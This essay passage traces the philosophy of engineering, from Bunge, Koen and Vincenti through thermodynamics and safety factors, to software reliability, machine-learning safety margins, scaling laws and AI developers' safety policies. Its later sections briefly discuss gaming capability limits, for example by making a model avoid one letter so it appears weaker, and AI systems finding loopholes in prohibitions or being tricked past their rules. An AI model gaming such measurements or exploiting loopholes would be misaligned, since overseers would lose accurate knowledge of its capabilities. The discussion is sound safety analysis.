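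Bunge's claim is about what justifies a rule, not where designs come from. He did not think that engineers simply deduce their designs from science. *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* (Bunge, 1999) defines technology as designing, repairing and maintaining artificial things "with the help of" science and mathematics. *From a Scientific Point of View* (Bunge, 2018) has a chapter called "Technology ≠ Applied Science".

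Petroski calls "applied science" a "patently false characterization" of engineering. An engineer designing a bridge over a river much wider and deeper than any bridged before has to sketch the bridge before she can calculate much, because she needs a shape to apply the equations to. Petroski compares the sketch to a scientist's hypothesis and the calculation to a test of it. This is a good argument that science cannot produce a design by itself, but it does not refute Bunge's point about rules, because the engineer still needs a reason to trust the formulas she uses for the test.

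Billy Vaughn Koen, an engineer at the University of Texas, rejects the distinction between laws and rules of thumb. In *Engineering Method*, Koen (2005) defines engineering as the use of heuristics to make the best change in a poorly understood situation with the resources available. A heuristic is a plausible aid to solving a problem, but the aid is ultimately "unjustified, incapable of justification, and fallible". Equations, graphs and correlations are all heuristics, and so is advice such as making only small changes to an established design. On this view, laws can never replace heuristics, because any new law is also a heuristic.

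Vincenti argued that engineers produce knowledge of their own. His cases include Durand and Lesley's propeller charts and the work of American engineers in the 1930s and 1940s on how an aeroplane should feel to its pilot. These engineers flew instrumented aircraft, compared the readings with pilots' opinions, and settled on measures such as how hard a pilot must pull on the stick for each extra *g* of acceleration. Engineers can use theory to predict that force for a given aircraft, but what the force should be depends on pilots' arm strength and preferences, so a better theory of airflow would not replace this number.

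Rankine had described something similar in a lecture at Glasgow in 1856. He proposed a third body of knowledge that connects the scientist's with the practical builder's. An engineer who has it can plan a machine without copying an old one. She can calculate the best performance that theory allows, measure how far a real machine falls short, and look for the cause. She can also judge whether a practical rule is based on reason, custom or error.

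His later theory of ships' propellers, which other engineers refined and applied to aircraft, shows how this works. Suppose an aircraft flies at 45 metres per second, and its propeller takes in 100 kilograms of air a second and speeds it up by 20 metres per second. The thrust is 100 × 20, or 2,000 newtons, whatever the shape of the blades.

useful power = 2,000 × 45 = 90 kilowatts

power given to the air = ½ × 100 × (65² − 45²) = 110 kilowatts

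The efficiency therefore cannot exceed 90/110, or 82 percent. Tests like Durand and Lesley's show how close a particular propeller comes to this theoretical limit.

### Does a fitted constant count as understanding?

Vincenti would count a table of Manning's *n* as knowledge because engineers can test it, extend it and teach it, even if nobody can derive the values. Bunge would also require a law behind the table. His example of a law is that the crime rate is a linear function of the unemployment rate, from which he derives the rule that creating jobs reduces crime. If that counts as a law, Manning's formula should too, because even if Bunge is right about crime, somebody has to fit the slope of the line to statistics, and the slope may differ between countries.

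Bunge could answer by accepting only laws derived from deeper ones, but that would exclude Nikuradse's formula for rough pipes, in which theory suggested the logarithm and tests supplied the constants. Understanding seems to come in degrees. An engineer who can use a test on water to predict the friction of air would understand more if she could calculate that friction from the equations of motion, but she already knows much more than somebody with a single measured value.

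### Is everything a heuristic?

In *The Engineering Method and the Heuristic*, Koen traces his slogan "All is heuristic" to 1965, when his professor gave him a book about a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. He read it twice in one night and concluded that even arithmetic was a heuristic, though a very good one. He then began looking for anything that was not a heuristic.

This conclusion goes further than Gödel's proof. He showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Neither result casts doubt on ordinary calculations, so an engineer has no reason to recheck arithmetic the way she would check whether an old pipe is still as smooth as the table assumes.

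If everything is a heuristic, calling something a heuristic does not distinguish a tested law from a guess. Koen's treatment of rival definitions of engineering has the same weakness. He argues that definitions such as applied science or trial and error fail as complete accounts but fit into his own as additional heuristics. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a definition that includes its rivals.

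The structural engineer William Bulleit (2015) offers a better version of the idea in *The Engineering Way of Thinking*. He says heuristics range from very crude to very sophisticated, and that engineering includes how engineers choose, use and change them. Koen can make a similar reply with his notion of the state of the art, the set of heuristics appropriate to a particular project at a particular time. Koen judges engineers against that set, not by whether the design succeeded. An engineer who guessed a friction factor when good tables were available would be at fault even if the pump worked.

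This reply saves the definition by restoring the difference between a law and a guess. To choose between two heuristics, an engineer must ask how widely each has been tested, how much the results scattered, and what would make it fail. Conservation of energy does far better on these questions than a guess. "Unjustified" is a poor description of a formula that has passed thousands of tests, even though Koen is right that no number of tests amounts to a final proof.

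### What thermodynamics added

People often cite the steam engine to show that practice can come before theory. Petroski calls thermodynamics an engineering science because it began as the study of something engineers had made. *From Commodification to the Common Good* (2019) separates the history of the relationship between science and technology from the question of how philosophers should understand it. Bunge could accept the historical point about the early steam engine and still ask what the engineers gained once they had a law.

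Engineers had greatly improved the steam engine without a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which date from 1712, turned about half a percent of the coal's heat into work. John Smeaton roughly doubled this in the 1770s after systematic tests on a small engine. James Watt found that an engine used several times as much steam as its cylinder could hold, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel and reached 2 or 3 percent. By the 1840s the best pumping engines in Cornwall, which used steam at higher pressure, reached about 10 percent.

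The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the central idea of thermodynamics in 1824, but few people noticed it until Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed it around 1850. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest at a low temperature. The largest fraction that any engine can turn into work is:

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. If an engine could exceed this limit, it could drive an ideal engine in reverse. Together, the two engines would move heat from cold to hot without outside work, which never happens.

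Cornish engineers already knew that steam at higher pressure saved coal. The theory explains why: water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, so the heat enters the engine hotter. With a condenser at 40°C, the limits are:

| Steam pressure (bar) | Boiling point (°C) | Largest possible efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16% |
| 10 | 180 | 31% |
| 100 | 311 | 46% |

The explanation also shows where the old rule stops working. Above about 221 bar, water no longer has a boiling point, so more pressure cannot raise it. At much lower pressures, an engineer who knows that temperature matters can heat the steam further after it leaves the water, without raising its pressure.

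Inventors could also use thermodynamics to rule out ideas. In 1853 John Ericsson tested a ship driven by hot-air engines with cylinders 14 feet across. Wire mesh caught heat from the outgoing air and returned it to the incoming air, and Ericsson believed his engine could use the same heat over and over. Such a mesh saves fuel, but it cannot return heat that the engine has already turned into work. The ship was slow, and its owners replaced the engines with steam.

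Rudolf Diesel's engine is stronger evidence for the value of theory, because he started from Carnot's limit. He had learned as a student how far steam engines fell short of it, and he set out to design an engine that came closer. He first planned to burn the fuel at a constant temperature, but that required impractical pressures, and he spent about four years changing the design in the workshop. The engine he demonstrated in 1897 turned 26 percent of its fuel's heat into work, roughly twice as much as a good steam engine did after more than a century of improvements.

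### Does better theory let engineers drop the factor?

Steam-engine designers still needed a fitted constant after they had the theory. Suppose steam enters a cylinder at 10 bar for the first quarter of the stroke. A valve then shuts, and the steam expands to four times its volume. If the pressure falls in proportion as the volume grows, the average pressure on the piston over the whole stroke is:

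(10/4) × (1 + ln 4) = 6.0 bar

The exhaust steam pushes back at about 1 bar, which leaves 5.0 bar. Real engines fell short of this because steam lost pressure in the valves and condensed on the cylinder walls. Designers therefore multiplied the calculated pressure by a "diagram factor" measured on similar engines. A typical value of 0.8 gives 4.0 bar.

The theory made the constant more useful but did not remove it. With the formula, designers could take the constant from an old engine and apply it to a similar new one, instead of running separate tests for every combination of steam pressure and valve setting. They still had to stay close to what they had tested, because longer expansion cooled the cylinder more and increased condensation.

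Rankine kept factors of safety as well. His tables gave good ordinary metalwork a factor of 3 for a dead load and 6 for a live one. Mechanics explains the doubling. Suppose a builder rests a weight *W* on a springy support of stiffness *k* and lets go all at once. The support moves a distance *d* before it stops, when the energy stored in it equals the work done by the weight:

*Wd* = ½*kd*², so *d* = 2*W*/*k*

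The same weight lowered gently would move the support only *W*/*k*, so sudden loading doubles the stress. A designer who knows this can leave out the doubling for a tank that fills slowly. She also knows that doubling is not enough for a weight that falls from a height, because the weight does extra work as it falls. But the calculation does not explain the factor of 3, so it gives her no basis for reducing that factor.

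Engineers who could calculate the effect of dents on thin cylinders could replace much of the knockdown factor, but they still needed an allowance for dents they had not measured. The equations governing turbulence are older than thermodynamics, but engineers still fit constants to model it. Better theory lets engineers drop the part of a factor that it explains, provided they can measure the quantities used in the calculation.

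### What an explanation adds

A rule often gives the same answer after somebody explains it. A buttress a quarter as deep as the span is no stronger because an engineer understands the line of thrust. The engineer does, however, have a better way to tell when the rule will fail:

| Support for the rule | Example | How engineers find its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | Masons' buttresses | By seeing failures |
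| Tests | Propeller charts | By noting the range of the tests |
| Tests and an explanation | Higher steam pressure saves coal | By asking when pressure stops raising the boiling point |
| Derivation from tested laws | Friction in smooth pipe flow | By checking the assumptions |

Even with a derived formula, engineers may need an experiment to find where it stops applying. Theory shows that the formula for laminar flow in a pipe will fail once the flow becomes turbulent, but the Reynolds number at which this can happen comes from tests.

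A theory may also explain only one of the things a rule does. Moisseiff's theory, for example, explained what a stiff deck did under traffic but not what it did in wind.

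## Does the practice carry over to software and machine learning?

A programmer usually has a theory of what one line of code will do, because the programming language defines it exactly, but large programs have still proved harder to guarantee than bridges. The computer scientist David Parnas explained why in 1985, after resigning from a panel that advised the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles.

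### Small changes with large effects

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, points out that traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous systems, in which a small change in input causes a small change in output. If a beam carries 1 percent more load, it sags 1 percent more. An engineer who has tested it at 100 and 150 kilonewtons therefore knows roughly what it will do at 125. A factor of safety also relies on this continuity. Buckling is an exception, but engineers know to look for it.

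A program can treat two neighbouring inputs completely differently. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can go up to 32,767, and adding one to that may turn it into −32,768 or stop the program. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a value too large for such a number. The software had worked on the Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal speed early in flight. The backup computer ran the same software and had just stopped for the same reason.

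Engineers can test a simple digital device in every possible state. Computer chips have far too many states for that, but Parnas explains that they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, so engineers can test one circuit thoroughly and copy it. Programs have little such repetition. Even a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

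Programmers can also use logic to prove that a program meets its specification. Parnas thought this was far from practical even for small systems, but in 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Such a proof cannot reveal mistakes in the specification. If Ariane 5's specification had assumed Ariane 4's speeds, a proof would not have revealed the error.

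Some margins, such as spare memory and processing time, do carry over to software. Parnas had seen programs survive partial failures when four conditions held: experience showed which failures were likely, parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. The missile shield met none of these conditions. Nobody could test it realistically, and programmers would have had no time to fix it during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

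### One failure in a billion

Testing can at least measure how often a program fails. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this would take for an aircraft control system that may fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours:

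| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

By the same arithmetic as for Stephenson's bridges, 95 percent confidence requires about three times as long without any failure.

Programmers fix faults as they find them, so they might hope to extrapolate future failure rates from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at the first stage and on 0.08 percent by the sixth. On a line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates, each repair cut the rate about fourfold. If the controller handles ten inputs a second, its target is about 3 failures per million billion inputs, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. The extrapolation also goes more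 than eleven powers of ten beyond the data, further outside a tested range than a hydraulic engineer would accept.

Several teams could write separate versions of the program, and the system could use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli object that the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and no feasible test can establish that independence at such low failure rates. Programmers on different teams may well find the same part of a problem difficult and make the same mistake.

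Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim scientifically is "relatively modest". A message quoted by Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, draws a rule of thumb from Littlewood's work: after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next *n* hours is about 50 percent. This follows if every hourly failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, because the chance of surviving another *n* hours is then:

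(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

For 1,000 hours this is 1,001/2,001, or just over half. A tester with good evidence from the design could start from a more favourable assumption, but would then rely on that evidence as well as on the test.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

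### Varshney's safety reserves

In machine learning, programmers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the rules that turn an input into an answer. A computer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on a set of examples. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that a low average error is not enough where errors can harm people. The examples may differ from the cases the model is later used on, and a doctor may use the model on only a handful of patients.

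Varshney applies the four groups of safety principles that Möller and Hansson had identified, including safety reserves. Let *θ* stand for something the designer does not know, such as which hospital's patients the model will see. *R*(*h*, *θ*) is the average loss, or cost of errors, of model *h* under that condition, and *R*\*(*θ*) is the loss of the best model the designer could have chosen if she had known *θ*. She then picks the model that minimises one of these:

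largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) / *R*\*(*θ*), by analogy with a factor of safety

largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*), by analogy with a margin

The two can favour different models. Suppose there are two hospitals, and the loss is the error rate:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1% | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 1.5% | 16% | 1.6 | 6 points |
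| Model 2 | 3% | 12% | 3.0 | 2 points |

The ratio favours model 1 and the difference favours model 2. If 90 percent of the examples come from hospital A, ordinary training also favours model 1, because its average error is 3.0 percent and model 2's is 3.9 percent. However, model 1 misdiagnoses 16 percent of the patients at hospital B.

The analogy with a factor of safety is loose. A thick pipe wall resists a surge whatever caused it, but the worst case here covers only the conditions the designer listed. If a third hospital uses a different scanner, neither reserve accounts for it.

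Varshney also treats a fairness rule as a safety factor. The first paper requires the ratio of harm in a protected group to harm in everyone else to be at least 4/5, which sets no upper limit on the protected group's harm. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) instead caps this ratio at 5/4. If the model wrongly rejects 8 percent of other loan applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 10 percent of the protected group.

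Their longer paper extends the scheme to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars. A model that sorts medical images can decline to answer and pass a difficult case to a person, but a machine that must react within milliseconds can only stop in a reasonable way. Declining also works only if the model can detect difficult cases. A model's confidence is usually low near the line between two categories. Where there were no training examples, the position of that line is a guess, so the model can be confident without good reason.

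Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that training for the worst case worked poorly by itself in large neural networks (models built from many layers of simple connected units). These networks could fit nearly every training example, so the worst group did almost as well as the best in training, and the gap appeared only on new cases. To make the method work, the researchers also had to limit how closely the networks fit the training examples.

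### Alchemy and artefacts

Neural networks have produced remarkable results with little theory to explain them. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy when he accepted a prize for a ten-year-old paper at the field's main conference in December 2017. He granted that alchemists had discovered useful things, including ways to make glass and dyes, but he objected to using methods that nobody understood to build systems in areas such as health care.

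Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineers have usually built things before anyone could explain them, citing the telescope and the steam engine. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked.

LeCun was right about the history, but Rahimi had asked what happens when a method stops working. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers and makes networks easier to train. Its inventors had said it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer steady. In 2018 researchers at MIT added noise that made the inputs unsteady, and the networks still trained about as well. The technique worked, but an engineer who relied on the explanation to predict where it would work could have gone wrong.

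Theory has since provided some help. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to set the sizes of the starting values and the training steps. This let them tune a model with 40 million parameters and apply the settings to one with 6.7 billion. As in Froude's work with model ships, theory shows how to scale a value that must still be found by measurement.

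Small tests can still mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with made-up numbers, in which a new design saves 10 percent of effort in a small model but makes a large one four times as efficient. A company that tested the design only on the small model might reject it.

Machine learning still lacks a full theory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that most AI techniques get intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of data.

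### Scaling laws

Companies use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict a language model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well that training worked. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, change the sign, and average over the text. A probability of a half gives a loss of 0.69 and a quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

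In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.99 for a model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. The researchers built the smaller model to compare it with the larger one, which had taken a similar amount of computing, and the smaller one did better.

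The formula is a correlation like those for pipe friction, and its constants are just as open to revision. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data in 2024 and obtained a different fit:

loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.35 + 2,085/*D*^0.37

With the exponents unrounded, this gives a loss of 1.97 for the same 70-billion-parameter model, within 2 percent of the original. But formulas that agree closely over the tested range can differ considerably beyond it. These two give different values for the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Under the first, the model's loss could still fall by 0.25, and under the second by only 0.16.

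Both formulas imply diminishing returns. In the first formula, increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduces the second term by 54 percent. If that term starts at 0.20, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.11 and the next by only 0.05.

### When the methods change

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these losses for METR, an independent evaluator. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it. Extending the earlier trend by nine months would have predicted a drop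 in loss of 0.017 instead of 0.117.

This does not show that the scaling laws are wrong. They relate loss to model size and the amount of training text for a given method, while OpenAI's chart relates loss to the date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the amount of computing. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

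Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the nearly flat trend reflected a delay at one company, and there was never much reason to extrapolate it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since the sample of code is small.

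Capabilities can also change while the loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

That index comes from the research group Epoch AI, which finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken more than three and a half years. The two kinds of model followed separate trends on most of the measures Epoch AI examined. One measure showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training had not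 focused on its conditions, which allowed models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

A fitted trend should be reported with the methods behind it, because it may not hold when those methods change, just as Moody's chart may not hold when a pipe is no longer clean. Someone who extrapolated the slow improvement of steam engines through the 1890s would not have predicted Diesel's engine.

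### Buffers in developers' policies

AI companies used scaling to set something like a safety margin. In their first published safety policies, in 2023 and 2024, they promised to repeat tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute counts better training methods as additional computing. OpenAI chose a factor of 2, Anthropic 4 and Google DeepMind 6.

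The interval between tests determines how much warning they must give. If a company tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that passes must still be at least a factor of four below the dangerous level. That leaves about seven months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and less than four months if it grows a hundredfold. The company may need that time to improve its security, as the crew at the Birmingham pit needed time to cast a concrete floor.

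The companies chose these factors by judgement, and all three have since revised their policies. They had no record of accidents to calibrate against and no measured scatter like that of a reactor correlation. Their factors differ threefold, a spread similar to that among railway engineers in the 1840s, who gave factors from 3 to 7. But the railway engineers were better placed than the AI companies, because they could measure an iron girder's strength by loading it until it broke.

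Pachocki now proposes limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. The proposal is closer to Peck's observational method than to a factor of safety, because it depends on a measurement and a response chosen in advance.

The difficulty is finding the right thing to measure. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own risks.

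In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits as one measure among several but warn that companies could game them. For example, a very capable model could be made never to use the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would then make it look less capable than it is. Companies, unlike steel beams, have a strong incentive to change their behaviour to suit the measurement. NASA's shifting definition of turbine failure is an earlier example of the same problem.

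### Byrnes and Achiam

Some people in AI safety want developers to adopt the established practices of other engineers more fully. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that rejecting these practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that smart people had made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out the behaviour and error tolerance required in each area of use.

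The physicist Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, disagrees. He had worked at a firm whose engineers built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers could not test the sensor there, yet it worked the first time. Byrnes attributes this kind of success to knowing exactly what the device must do, what conditions it will meet, and how its performance follows from its parts. Engineers also compare their calculations with detailed test data to find effects the calculations leave out.

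He then imagines someone telling an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do what a capable person can, to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for Amazon's cloud-computing business in 1994, because the business did not yet exist. The system would also change the world it worked in, so its designers could not list in advance the conditions it would face.

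Byrnes considers the objection that a specification need only say what the system must not do, such as break the law. He replies that a clever system would find loopholes in a long list of prohibitions, and that if designers could make it follow the spirit of the list, a single line would be enough. His second claim goes too far, because a detailed list also settles what people mean by the spirit in disputed cases, as laws and regulations do.

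*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) defends detailed specifications partly on these grounds. Barak wants systems to follow clear rules precisely and to interpret unclear ones as a reasonable person would. For high-stakes uses, he wants compliance to as many nines as necessary (99.99 percent is four nines), though he says nobody yet knows how to achieve this. He also argues that people already keep companies and software compliant without fully understanding them.

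The history of engineering supports Barak up to a point. Masons and propeller designers did well with little theory, but only while new work resembled the old. Barak notes that it took 50 years to reduce the death rate per kilometre flown about a hundredfold, and that AI developers will not have 50 years. Airlines could also count crashes, but the failures of a general AI system are harder to count because it can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

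A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested starting smaller, for instance by making a language model resist certain hacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes answered that this would be reliability without robustness. A car may be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. Despite years of work, nobody has built a language model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

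Narrow reliability is still useful when the task stays narrow, but it helps less as tasks get longer. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uncorrected error at each step, independent of the other steps, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. Another reader pointed out that a data centre runs many copies of a model, which can check each other. That helps with random errors, but copies of one model share its flaws, just as Ariane's two computers had the same flaw.

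Byrnes considers engineering discipline the minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but says that nobody knows how to apply it to AGI. He and Achiam therefore disagree mainly about whether specifications would help before anyone understands how to make a system follow them. The learned turbulence model that kept the law of the wall is a small example of what Byrnes wants, because a known constraint helped it work at speeds outside its training data.

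### Are bridges ever proved safe?

AI-safety researchers had argued earlier over whether mathematical proof could provide that understanding. One side said that engineers who had never heard of resonance, the build-up of motion when pushes arrive in time with a structure's natural swing, could not have proved a bridge safe against it. The engineers would either have failed to find a proof or have based one on unrealistic assumptions.

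The other side replied that a proof can cover dangers nobody has named. If engineers prove that a bridge stays up under every force within certain limits of strength and frequency, resonance cannot bring it down while those limits hold. They can then measure whether real forces stay within the limits.

The sceptic also defended imperfect methods with an example. Suppose you have to say whether 21 tosses of a coin produced more heads than tails. You could build a simple machine that misreads each toss 1 percent of the time, or attempt a perfect machine that you have only an even chance of finishing. The simple machine gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time, whereas attempting the perfect one gives you the right answer 75 percent of the time, if you guess whenever you fail to finish. But the simple machine does well because its errors are few and independent. If a single fault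 could make it misread every toss, you could not tell from the 1 percent error rate on each toss what would happen when that fault occurred.

A proof that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was safe would have had the same weakness. An engineer in 1938 could have proved that the bridge would withstand any wind force up to a fixed limit, even at resonance. But the forces that destroyed it came from the deck's own movement and grew as the deck twisted further, so they would have exceeded any limit she had based on measurements of a stationary deck.
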